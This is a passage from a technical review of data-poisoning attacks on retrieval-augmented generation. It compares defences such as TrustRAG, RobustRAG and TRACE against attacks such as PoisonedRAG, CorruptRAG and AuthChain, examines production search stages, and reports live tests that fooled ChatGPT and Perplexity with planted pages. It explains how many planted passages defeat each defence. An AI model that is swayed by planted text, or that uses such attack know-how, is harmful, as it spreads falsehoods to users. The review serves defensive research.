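Weighting sources by reliability could further raise the number of planted passages needed. If a trusted encyclopedia's passages had three votes each and all others had one, two encyclopedia passages naming Sauron would have six votes, and the attacker would need seven planted passages. But an attacker who could edit the encyclopedia would also get three votes per passage. Attackers can manipulate search rank and publication date, so Xiang and colleagues don't use either as a sign of reliability. ReliabilityRAG, a more recent defence for web search, also has a proof of robustness.

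Some guarantees are too weak to be useful. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduces RAGuard, which retrieves 15 passages instead of five. It removes those with unnatural wording or an unusually close match to the question, then gives the model up to five of the rest. Let x be the share of the corpus that is poisoned, multiplied by the chance that a poisoned passage gets past the filters. The paper's theorem says that accuracy will be at least

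1 − exp(−k × x × (1/2 − x)² / 3)

When k = 5, this is at most about 3% for any x. The theorem also assumes that the model answers correctly whenever most of its passages are benign, but one-passage attacks such as CorruptRAG show that it often doesn't.

RAGuard's measured results are much better than its guarantee. With five planted passages per question, the system answered 97% to nearly 100% of questions correctly. On Natural Questions, accuracy began to fall when the attacker planted more than seven, because too few relevant genuine passages were left to fill the context. These figures may be too high, since the paper also reports 99.8% to 100% accuracy without an attack. Its target questions came from Zou and colleagues, and PaLM 2 answered only 70% to 83% of them correctly in the original test.

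### Detectors that work best against one passage

An attacker writes a planted passage for a particular question, so its similarity score is often well above those of the genuine passages. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors based on this difference. One measures the gap between scores in the context, and another measures their spread. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system refuses to answer. The researchers set the thresholds on 500 unattacked questions, aiming for false alarms on 1% of them.

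On HotpotQA, both detectors caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. Five planted passages fill the whole context and all score highly, leaving no genuine passage for them to stand out from.

The table compares the gap detector with the voting and clustering defences under the same attacks. It shows how many replies out of 100 still contained the target answer. KeywordAgg is Dahal and Xiong's adaptation of RobustRAG's keyword vote, and they also adapted TrustRAG, so these results are not exact tests of the original defences.

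| Defence | HotpotQA, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, one planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 96 | 64 | 92 |
| Score-gap detector | 1 | 96 | 32 | 91 |
| KeywordAgg | 60 | 91 | 42 | 82 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 32 | 46 | 14 |

Even with false alarms on 20% of clean questions, none of the six score detectors the researchers tried caught more than 4 of the 96 HotpotQA attacks with five passages, so the choice of threshold doesn't fully explain their failure. The gap detector failed in the same way with Mistral 7B, catching 78 of 80 successful attacks with one planted passage and none of 100 with five.

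One detector flagged contexts whose lowest score was unusually low, but the five-passage attack made the lowest score unusually high. Reversing the rule would have separated the poisoned contexts from the clean ones almost perfectly. Dahal and Xiong chose not to, because that would have meant designing the detector around the attack they were testing. An operator could include such a rule from the start, but would need to test it against other attacks.

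KeywordAgg did little against five planted passages because nearly all the votes came from them. Its failure against one planted passage on HotpotQA is more surprising. A genuine HotpotQA passage read separately may not contain a complete answer, while the planted passage does, so the planted answer may win with the only vote. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into simpler ones. The lenient keyword threshold may also have contributed, if Dahal and Xiong kept it.

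### Filters that work best against several passages

TrustRAG first groups the retrieved passages by the similarity of their vectors and the words they share. It removes unusually tight clusters, because passages written to support the same false answer tend to be very alike. It then has the model compare the remaining passages with what it learned in training and resolve any conflicts.

A single planted passage has no near-copies to cluster with, so TrustRAG has to rely on the conflict check. This fits the string counts on HotpotQA, where TrustRAG left the count at 60 with one planted passage but cut it from 96 to 32 with five. By the language-model judge's count, TrustRAG did help with one planted passage, but it helped more with five, cutting endorsed false answers from 77 to 9.

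Jung and colleagues also found that the number of planted passages affects voting and clustering defences in opposite ways. They tested CorruptRAG with one planted passage and the *PoisonedRAG* attack with ten. A language-model judge scored attack success, and the rates were averaged over three models and three datasets. The voting defence, Divide-and-Vote, has the model answer from separate parts of the context and takes a vote.

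| Defence | CorruptRAG, one planted | *PoisonedRAG*, ten planted |
|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Vote | 17% | 57% |
| RobustRAG | 41% | 49% |
| TrustRAG | 24% | 9% |

CorruptRAG, the one-passage attack, uses passages that are more persuasive than plain false claims, so the columns differ in more than the number of passages. Divide-and-Vote still did much better against this attack than against the ten-passage one, although the more persuasive text should have made it harder to stop. TrustRAG did better against the ten-passage attack. RobustRAG's weak result against one passage may be another effect of keeping keywords that get only one vote.

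TRACE, a detector that Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, looks for repetition more directly. It calculates which words in each passage most influence the model to give an answer. If the same influential word appears in at least four of the five passages, TRACE treats it as a possible target answer and repeats the analysis to find the words that push the model toward it. It raises an alarm if any of those words is influential in at least three passages.

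| Planted passages in a context of five | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 5 | 88% |

TRACE also raises false alarms on 13% of clean questions. It detects a single planted passage only 10% of the time, so an alarm is not evidence that a single passage has been planted.

Looser thresholds raised detection to 68% with one planted passage and 90% with three. But TRACE identified part of the target answer in only 8% of cases with one passage, compared with 73% with three, so most of the one-passage alarms probably had little to do with the attack. Chen and colleagues argue that planting fewer passages to avoid detection also weakens the attack. That is true of plain false claims, but much less so of attacks designed for a single passage.

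TRACE can't distinguish repeated falsehoods from genuine agreement. It raised a false alarm in 39% of tests on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer. Retrieving more passages makes false alarms more common because words have more chances to recur. With the same thresholds, the false alarm rate rose from 13% at k = 5 to 58% at k = 10 and 85% at k = 20.

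An operator could combine a score detector, which is strong against one planted passage, with TrustRAG, which is strong against five. Dahal and Xiong didn't test that combination or any budget between one and five. Three planted passages in a context of five might win a vote and make the gap in scores less clear, while forming a less obvious cluster than five would, so the results at one and five may not hold for budgets in between.

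### Asking the model to weigh the evidence

InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support an answer before it chooses one. AstuteRAG has the model combine the passages with what it learned in training and check them against each other over several rounds. Neither method takes a vote or looks for clusters.

*One Shot Dominance* tested the defences against its own attack, AuthChain, which cites authorities, and against a plain false claim. Each attack planted one passage. The figures are success rates averaged over six models.

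| Attack and dataset | No defence | InstructRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthChain, HotpotQA | 87% | 46% | 41% |
| AuthChain, MS-MARCO | 82% | 39% | 29% |
| AuthChain, Natural Questions | 78% | 41% | 29% |
| Plain claim, HotpotQA | 60% | 36% | 16% |
| Plain claim, MS-MARCO | 45% | 29% | 8% |
| Plain claim, Natural Questions | 56% | 29% | 8% |

AstuteRAG nearly stopped the plain claim on two datasets, but AuthChain still succeeded on 29% of their questions. Results also varied widely between models. On Natural Questions, AuthChain succeeded against AstuteRAG 47% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 11% with DeepSeek-V3.

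A single passage can still get through because these defences rely on the model to select the most convincing evidence. They make it harder for planted text to override genuine text, but the attacker doesn't need to outnumber the genuine passages. AstuteRAG also depends on the model's existing knowledge of the subject, so it would probably work less well on a company's internal documents.

### Accuracy when nobody is attacking

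A real system retrieves no planted passages for most questions, so even a small loss of accuracy on those questions caused by a defence can outweigh the benefit of stopping a rare attack.

In Xiang and colleagues' tests, RobustRAG mostly caused only a small loss of accuracy on short answers. With Mistral on RealtimeQA, accuracy was 69% without the defence, 71% with the keyword version and 62% with the probability version. Reading passages in groups of three removed the probability version's seven-point loss but lowered the certified accuracy, because one planted passage then affects the vote of its whole group. The loss was larger for written biographies, where the keyword version lowered Mistral's score from 78 to 65 out of 100. Responses also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long with the defence.

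Dahal and Xiong's adapted version did worse. Of 92 clean Natural Questions queries whose answers the judge had marked correct without a defence, KeywordAgg kept 56 correct and got at least 17 wrong. The judge's verdicts on the rest were uncertain.

The downside of TrustRAG depends on how much the system relies on retrieved passages. Jung and colleagues tested it on HotpotQA and on NeoQA, a dataset about invented events that no model could have learned about in training.

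| Dataset | Accuracy with no passages | Accuracy with ordinary RAG | Accuracy with TrustRAG | Retrieved passages TrustRAG removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37% | 49% | 44% | 13% |
| NeoQA | 3% | 29% | 6% | 91% |

TrustRAG lost almost half of the accuracy that retrieval had added on HotpotQA and about 90% of it on NeoQA, where accuracy stayed between 4% and 13% at every clustering threshold tested. Jung and colleagues were presenting an attack designed to get past such defences, so they had a reason to look for TrustRAG's weaknesses. Even so, the NeoQA result is a serious problem for a defence meant to protect systems that supply new or private facts.

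The RAGuard paper also found that, with no attack, TrustRAG removed 21% of genuine passages on Natural Questions, 33% on HotpotQA and 47% on MS-MARCO. RAGuard removed 3% to 6%. TrustRAG's HotpotQA figure is well above Jung and colleagues' 13%, so the loss evidently depends on how researchers set TrustRAG up.

The score detectors affect clean questions the least, refusing about one in a hundred and leaving the other answers unchanged. When they detect an attack, however, the user gets a refusal rather than the correct answer.

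If one question in a thousand were targeted by a five-passage attack, TRACE would raise about 150 false alarms for every attack it caught. Chen and colleagues recommend using it only to select cases for a further check.

Without an attack, average accuracy across the three datasets was 76% to 83% with InstructRAG and 77% to 88% with AstuteRAG. *One Shot Dominance* doesn't report how the same models did on those questions without either defence, so it is unknown how much the defences lower accuracy when there is no attack.

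## Whether the benchmark numbers carry over to production search

Most of the systems tested so far consist of a retriever and a language model, and the researchers put the planted passages straight into the corpus. A production system also decides which pages to accept, splits them into passages, removes copies, and may run two kinds of search at once. A second model often reorders the results. The system may also rewrite the question before searching, or search several times. Any of these steps can change how many planted passages reach the language model.

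Researchers have measured some of these steps, usually one at a time and on benchmark questions. Most of the steps lower the attack's success rate modestly, and a determined attacker can partly reverse that drop. The amount of correct text on the subject matters more. Live tests on commercial products also suggest this. One invented page was enough for an attack to succeed when nothing else online covered the subject, but planted pages had much less effect when genuine pages covered it too.

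### Getting into the corpus

If moderators and filters let through a share *a* of what an attacker submits, the attacker must submit about N/*a* passages to get N into the corpus. If one submission in five survives, a budget of five takes about 25 submissions. An attacker who needs only one passage has an 89% chance of getting at least one through with ten submissions (1 − 0.8^10). This assumes each submission succeeds or fails independently, which favors the attacker, since a moderator who finds one false passage may look for others.

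Qian studied a small part of this step using a simplified, Wikipedia-style review. Reviewers judged 78% of the passages from SilentRetrieval, the fluent one-passage attack, likely to survive, compared with 12% from an earlier attack that produces gibberish. The reviewers saw only the text, but real editors can also check the author's history and the sources cited, so actual survival rates are probably lower.

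Automatic filters catch clumsy text but miss most fluent text. Qian tested a filter that rejects passages with high perplexity, a sign of unnatural writing. It caught 94.2% of the passages from Joint-GCG, an attack that produces less fluent text, and 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's. Two detectors that use more elaborate methods caught about a third of SilentRetrieval's. Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity filter strict enough to catch most of their planted passages would also reject a large share of the genuine ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested such a filter against Zou's attack on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 60%.

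### Splitting documents and removing copies

How a system splits its documents seems to matter little, at least within the narrow range that Pereira and colleagues tested. They compared passages of 512 and 768 tokens (words or pieces of words), with overlaps of 64 and 100 tokens between neighbouring passages. Neither setting consistently changed how often the system retrieved planted text or gave the target answer. Their planted documents were single paragraphs, which would probably fit in one passage at either size, so the test provides little evidence about long planted pages, which a system would split into several passages.

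To remove exact copies, Zou and colleagues computed a fingerprint of every text in the corpus and deleted any text whose fingerprint matched another's. The attack's success rate stayed the same on all three datasets. GPT-4 had written each false claim separately, so no two planted passages were identical, and even a one-character difference changes the fingerprint.

Removing near-copies could do much more. To do this, the system compares the content of passages, for example by the similarity of their vectors or the number of phrases they share, and keeps only one from each group of very similar passages. Five passages planted for one question support the same false answer and repeat much of the same wording, so the system may well group them together, keep one, and give the other four places to the next passages in the ranking.

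Dahal and Xiong's tests suggest that this would cut the success of plain false claims by roughly a third. It would not reduce the success of an attack designed for a single passage.

A limit on how many passages can come from one source would have the same effect on an attacker who puts all five on one website, even if they are worded differently. The budget would then be measured in sources instead of passages, and an attacker would need five websites to get five passages into the context. That is more work than writing five paragraphs, but it would hardly stop a company that already runs several sites.

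Both measures also remove genuine evidence. If three newspapers print the same agency report, near-copy removal leaves only one correct passage alongside the planted one. An operator would have to decide what counts as a source. If all of Wikipedia counted as one source, a system that searches only Wikipedia would be left with a single passage.

Zou and colleagues tested the removal of exact copies only. The closest evidence on removing near-copies comes from TrustRAG, the defence that looks for unusually tight clusters of passages. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of the five-passage attack from 62% to 5% and raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 68%. These results show that similarity among planted passages can help detect them. But TrustRAG discards a suspicious cluster instead of keeping one member, and it also has the model check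 the remaining passages for conflicts, so the results don't show how well a simple near-copy filter would work.

### Other retrievers and combined search

Many of the tests use Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and answers. In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) found it more vulnerable than most retrievers to an untargeted attack that corrupts documents at random. At the highest poisoning rate they tested, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by nearly 21% with Contriever and by about 2% to 4% with three other retrievers. The choice of retriever matters less for targeted passages, since Zou and colleagues' attack worked about as well with ANCE as with Contriever.

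Poisoning can succeed less often when the attacker has tuned a passage to a different retriever from the one the system uses. Qian tuned passages to Contriever and tested them on two commercial embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search. The success rate fell from 57.5% with Contriever to 39.8% with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and 34.6% with Cohere's embed-v3.

Production systems often combine vector search with a keyword search such as BM25, an arrangement called hybrid search. The system has to merge two ranked lists. Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *RIPRAG*, merge them by reciprocal rank fusion, a common method that ignores the original scores and uses only the ranks. In its usual form, a passage's score is

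1/(60 + vector rank) + 1/(60 + keyword rank)

Suppose a planted passage ranks first in the vector search but only 50th in the keyword search. Its combined score is 1/61 + 1/110, or 0.0255. A genuine passage that ranks fifth in both scores 2/65, or 0.0308, so it ranks higher. Hybrid search therefore penalises passages that do well in only one kind of search. A planted passage that contains the question's own words can do well in both. If it ranks first in one and second in the other, it scores 0.0325, which is higher than either of the other two passages.

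In Qian's test, adding keyword search lowered SilentRetrieval's success only slightly, from 57.5% to 52.3%. Keyword search can also be more vulnerable than the vector search it is combined with. Pereira and colleagues compared three kinds of retriever, using planted text that repeated key terms from the question. Attack success was 7.3 percentage points lower with vector search than with BM25, a keyword search method, and 14.3 points lower with a retriever that follows links between related documents.

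### Reranking by a second model

An ordinary retriever encodes the question and each passage separately, which makes it fast but less accurate than a reranker. A reranker reads the question together with one passage at a time and gives the pair a relevance score. This is too slow for a whole corpus, so the system reranks only the candidates from the first search and keeps the few that score highest.

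Qian tested reranking, hybrid search and a voting defence inspired by RobustRAG, separately and together. The attacker planted one passage per question, and the model was Llama 2 7B. The last column is the success rate divided by the retrieval rate.

| System | Planted passage in top 5 | ASR | Success once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 76.8% | 57.5% | 75% |
| Vector search and reranker | 62.4% | 46.8% | 75% |
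| Hybrid search | 68.1% | 52.3% | 77% |
| Hybrid search and reranker | 54.7% | 41.5% | 76% |
| Vector search and voting | 76.8% | 38.2% | 50% |
| Hybrid search, reranker and voting | 54.7% | 25.6% | 47% |

The last column is almost constant until voting is added. Hybrid search and reranking evidently work only by keeping the planted passage out of the context, and have no effect on a passage that gets through. This makes sense because a reranker scores passages by relevance, and a planted passage is relevant. Voting does lower the last column, so combining the two kinds of defence gives more protection than using either alone.

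The full combination more than halves the attack's success rate, but answers take six times as long. With ten passages instead of five, the success rate falls further, to 21.3%, but answers take eleven times as long as they did originally. Nearly all the added time comes from voting, since the reranker adds only 120 milliseconds. If an operator drops voting to avoid the delay, the attack succeeds 41.5% of the time.

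Bigger rerankers helped a little more. The one in the table, with 22 million parameters, left the planted passage in the top ten for 73.2% of questions. One with 33 million parameters lowered that to 68.9%. One with 220 million lowered it to 68.4% but added almost twice as much delay as the 33-million one.

An attacker who expects a reranker can tune passages to it too. When Qian tuned passages to the reranker as well as the retriever, success against vector search with reranking rose from 46.8% to 51.2%, recovering about two-fifths of the success lost to reranking. Against hybrid search with reranking, it rose from 41.5% to 44.1%. Tuning each passage took 42 to 51 minutes instead of 15. This attacker used the same family of reranker as the defender, so a real attacker who had to guess the reranker would probably gain less. Qian didn't test these passages against the voting defence.

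Xi and colleagues tested a different attacker, who knows nothing about the system's parts but can plant documents, ask questions and see the answers. Over many rounds, the attacker trains a small language model to write documents that work. The researchers compared these documents with a plain false claim in two systems, both with k = 10 and a reranker. One system used only vector search and the other used hybrid search. The results are averages over four models (GLM4-9B, Qwen3-8B, InternLM2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp), with one planted document per question.

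| Attack and dataset | Vector search and reranker | Hybrid search and reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain claim, Natural Questions | 35% | 31% |
| Plain claim, HotpotQA | 52% | 52% |
| Plain claim, MS-MARCO | 25% | 26% |
| Trained attacker, Natural Questions | 72% | 71% |
| Trained attacker, HotpotQA | 83% | 84% |
| Trained attacker, MS-MARCO | 65% | 68% |

On average, the more elaborate search made almost no difference to either attack. But individual results for the trained attacker changed a lot. On Natural Questions, its success rate rose from 72% to 94% with GLM4-9B and fell from 89% to 62% with InternLM2.5. Both systems had a reranker, so the table can't show how much reranking helped.

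Training the attacker takes a great deal of interaction with the target, which Xi and colleagues acknowledge a real system might limit or detect. Some of the documents the attacker learned to write also contain explicit instructions to the model about what to answer, which would be easier to spot than an ordinary false claim.

An operator can also train a reranker to recognise planted text. Choi and colleagues trained one to score genuine passages above corrupted versions of them. It picked the top five of 50 retrieved passages and consistently reduced the damage from their attack. However, they made the training examples with the same method as the attack, so the result doesn't show whether the reranker would work against other methods.

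### Rewritten questions

Many systems have a language model rephrase the user's question before they search, so the query no longer has the wording the attacker's passage was written to match. In Zou and colleagues' test, rephrasing lowered the attack's success by 6 to 12 points, depending on the dataset, and by 4 to 9 points when the attacker had the retriever's parameters.

Zhang and colleagues found even smaller effects with GPT-4o mini. Rephrasing left the same five-passage attack at 62% on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG, the attack that presents the correct answer as outdated, fell from 88% to 83% in its natural-prose version and rose from 89% to 96% in its fixed-pattern version.

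Some systems go further and use HyDE, in which a model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system searches for passages that resemble it. Xi and colleagues tested both methods on InternLM2.5 with hybrid search, a reranker and one planted document.

| Attack and dataset | Original question | Rephrased | HyDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain claim, Natural Questions | 39% | 35% | 32% |
| Plain claim, HotpotQA | 59% | 60% | 58% |
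| Plain claim, MS-MARCO | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Trained attacker, Natural Questions | 62% | 51% | 60% |
| Trained attacker, HotpotQA | 86% | 78% | 78% |
| Trained attacker, MS-MARCO | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The loss is usually under ten points and never stops the attack, because the system is still searching for the same fact. The loss is largest on MS-MARCO, as in Zou and colleagues' test.

Conversation changes the search more than rephrasing does. Zhang and colleagues built a system that rewrites each question using everything said so far, and they split target questions into a series of smaller ones. Attacks became less effective, and the researchers thought this was because the rewritten question no longer retrieved passages planted for the original. Earlier dialogue also weakened the AuthChain attack in *One Shot Dominance*, but probably because the dialogue itself contained correct evidence.

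### Systems that check or repeat their searches

Zou and colleagues tested their five-passage attack on three more elaborate designs. Self-RAG uses a model trained to decide when retrieved text is useful and to criticise its own answers. Corrective RAG uses a small model to assess the quality of the retrieved passages. A ReAct agent repeatedly writes down a thought, searches and reads the results until it is ready to answer.

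| Dataset | Ordinary RAG | Self-RAG | Corrective RAG | ReAct agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 77% | 78% | 72% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 87% | 76% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 73% | 74% | 52% |

Self-RAG and Corrective RAG retrieved the same number of planted passages as ordinary RAG, so their lower rates come from what happened after retrieval. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra checks, because Self-RAG also uses its own language model. Both designs mostly check whether passages are relevant, but about nine in ten or more of the retrieved passages were planted and written to be relevant, so a relevance check gives little basis for rejecting them.

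The agent resisted best, though the reason is less clear. It writes its own search phrases. When asked how many episodes a season of *Chicago Fire* has, for example, it searches for the season's name, which matches a passage planted for the full question less closely. Attack success fell furthest from its starting point on HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. HotpotQA questions combine facts from several articles, and an agent is likely to look these up one at a time, which may explain the drop. On MS-MARCO, planted passages were already hardest to retrieve.

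Repeated searching can also help an attacker. If each search has a 40% chance of returning a planted passage, three independent searches have a 78% chance of returning at least one (1 − 0.6³). The extra searches also return more genuine passages, so the net effect depends on the mix. Zou and colleagues' agent could only search a fixed corpus and give an answer. Current search agents can also open pages, follow links and compare sources, and these results don't show whether these abilities make them safer.

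Some systems skip retrieval when the model seems able to answer without it. Zhang and colleagues tested six advanced designs and found that most remained vulnerable, but attacks were much less effective against those that retrieve only when needed, such as FLARE. Skipping retrieval keeps planted passages from affecting answers about facts the model already knows, but it offers little protection for questions about recent events or private documents.

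### Subjects with plenty of correct text

The corpus itself changes the results more than any of these stages. The extra correct passages in Zhang and colleagues' expanded versions of Natural Questions nearly stopped plain false claims from working. The share of questions answered correctly under attack rose from 27% on the original corpus to 65% and 89% on the two expanded ones.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on two more datasets, SQuAD (questions written about Wikipedia paragraphs) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). The figures are success rates with GPT-4o mini.

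| Attack and dataset | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false claims, SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% |
| Plain false claims, BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| CorruptRAG (natural prose), SQuAD | 96% | 65% | 33% |
| CorruptRAG (natural prose), BoolQ | 91% | 48% | 18% |

CorruptRAG's fixed-pattern version did far worse because fewer of its passages were retrieved. On the original Natural Questions, an average of 4.3 of its passages reached each context. On the medium expansion, the average was 0.35, so at most about a third of contexts contained one, and the attack succeeded on 14% of questions. In their introduction, the researchers say this version held up well on the expanded data, but their results show that only the natural-prose version did.

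A production corpus may resemble the original datasets for some questions and the expanded ones for others. Thousands of web pages identify who runs a famous company, but an internal wiki may have only one page that identifies who runs a particular project. The same search software could therefore be hard to poison on the first question and easy to poison on the second. The expansions probably overstate the protection for most web subjects, because the researchers chose text that was close to the target questions and gave the answer, while ordinary pages often discuss a subject without answering the question.

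### Rival attackers

A popular question may attract more than one attacker. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give elections and product comparisons as examples. They ran seven attacks alone and then against each other, with two to seven attackers targeting the same question in each round. Each attacker had a different false answer, and the researchers swapped the answers between attackers so that none benefited from an easier one. The retrieval score below is F1, which has a maximum of 1.

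| Attack | ASR alone | ASR with rivals | Retrieval score alone | Retrieval score with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever known | 84% | 12% | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 74% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Some of this fall is unavoidable, because the attackers want different answers and can't all succeed. Seven equally good attackers would each win about 14% of the time. But the results were very uneven. GASLITE, which tunes its passages closely to the retriever, kept nearly all its places in the context and pushed out the other attackers' passages. The version of PoisonedRAG that works without knowing the retriever did far better than AdvDecoding when each attacked alone, but lost to it when they competed.

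Planting five passages is enough to fill a context of five only if nobody else plants passages that rank higher. Attackers who could see what a rival had planted usually did better. ContentPoison, a weak attack, never succeeded when it went first against one rival, but it succeeded on 40% of questions when it went second and could read that rival's text.

None of this makes the system safer for users, who may just get a different false answer when one attacker loses to another. Chen and colleagues report similar trends with newer models, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and with different values of N and k.

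### Tests on live products

All the measurements so far come from systems that researchers built themselves. Commercial products use search engines whose ranking is secret, and a test on them covers every stage at once, from crawling to the final answer. Such a test can show that a planted page changed the answer, but usually not which stage failed to filter it out.

The best-known case is the BBC reporter Thomas Germain's page about hot-dog-eating journalists. It fooled ChatGPT and Google, although the site gets little traffic, according to Scientific American's interview. The products may still have used the site's reputation in ranking it, because a ranking only compares pages with each other, and a little-known site can come first when no better page matches the question. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Google's figures showed no search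 interest in the topic, which made it easy to dominate.

Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled, and that other chatbots sometimes noted that the claims might be a joke. Germain then added a line to the page saying that it was not satire. This seemed to make those chatbots treat the claims as serious, though a page's own assurance is weak evidence.

Claude's resistance in the live test fits a benchmark result from Zhang and colleagues, who compared ten language models on the same poisoned contexts and found Claude clearly the most resistant. Another possible explanation for the live result is that Claude's search never returned Germain's page. The accounts don't say which pages each product retrieved.

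Choi and colleagues ran a more systematic test on ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine that answers with a language model. They made up several people, published pages about them on sites such as LinkedIn and Blogger, and checked that both products answered questions about these people correctly. Then they published corrupted versions of the pages. They did the same for rare species, which already had genuine pages.

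| Subject and product | Answers that retrieved planted pages | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, ChatGPT | 99% | 100% | 5% |
| Invented people, Perplexity | 99% | 100% | 35% |
| Rare species, ChatGPT | 20% | 100% | 85% |
| Rare species, Perplexity | 40% | 100% | 85% |

Answers about even a rare frog were much better protected from planted pages than answers about an invented person. ChatGPT's protection seems to have come mostly from its search, which retrieved planted pages for only 20% of its answers about species. Its accuracy still fell by 15 points, so the pages usually did harm when they were retrieved. Perplexity retrieved them twice as often but lost the same 15 points, so it must have handled the pages it found better.

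Choi and colleagues measured lost accuracy, not attack success rates, and an answer could lose accuracy without repeating the planted claim. For example, Perplexity gave the right shape for a frog's snout before the attack, but afterwards said that sources disagreed about it. The researchers also told both products to compare sources, explain contradictions and prefer reliable sources. Ordinary users rarely ask for that, so they might get worse answers than the table suggests. There were only five questions per subject, so small differences between the products mean little.

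The two live tests cover subjects with no genuine pages, subjects with a few made by the researchers, and subjects with some real coverage. Neither covers a question that thousands of pages answer, such as who runs a famous company. The expanded datasets suggest that a plain false page would nearly always fail on such a question. A page that calls the accepted answer outdated might succeed more often, especially if the answer could have changed.

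Commercial questions fall somewhere in between. Many pages discuss which product or clinic is best, but few are neutral and no single answer is correct. According to Futurism, Harpreet Chatha, who runs a search consultancy, told the BBC that a company can publish a ranking with itself in first place and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite it. Chatha gave Google's AI results for hair transplant clinics in Turkey as a real example. A company can do this without hiding or inventing facts, and benchmarks that score answers as true or false can't measure the effect.

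Neither live test compares one planted page with five or changes how many pages the product reads, so neither gives a poison budget for a commercial search product. Such a test would be hard to run responsibly. Choi and colleagues kept their live experiment small because spreading misinformation widely could do harm, and anyone testing a well-covered subject would have to publish falsehoods where other people might find them.
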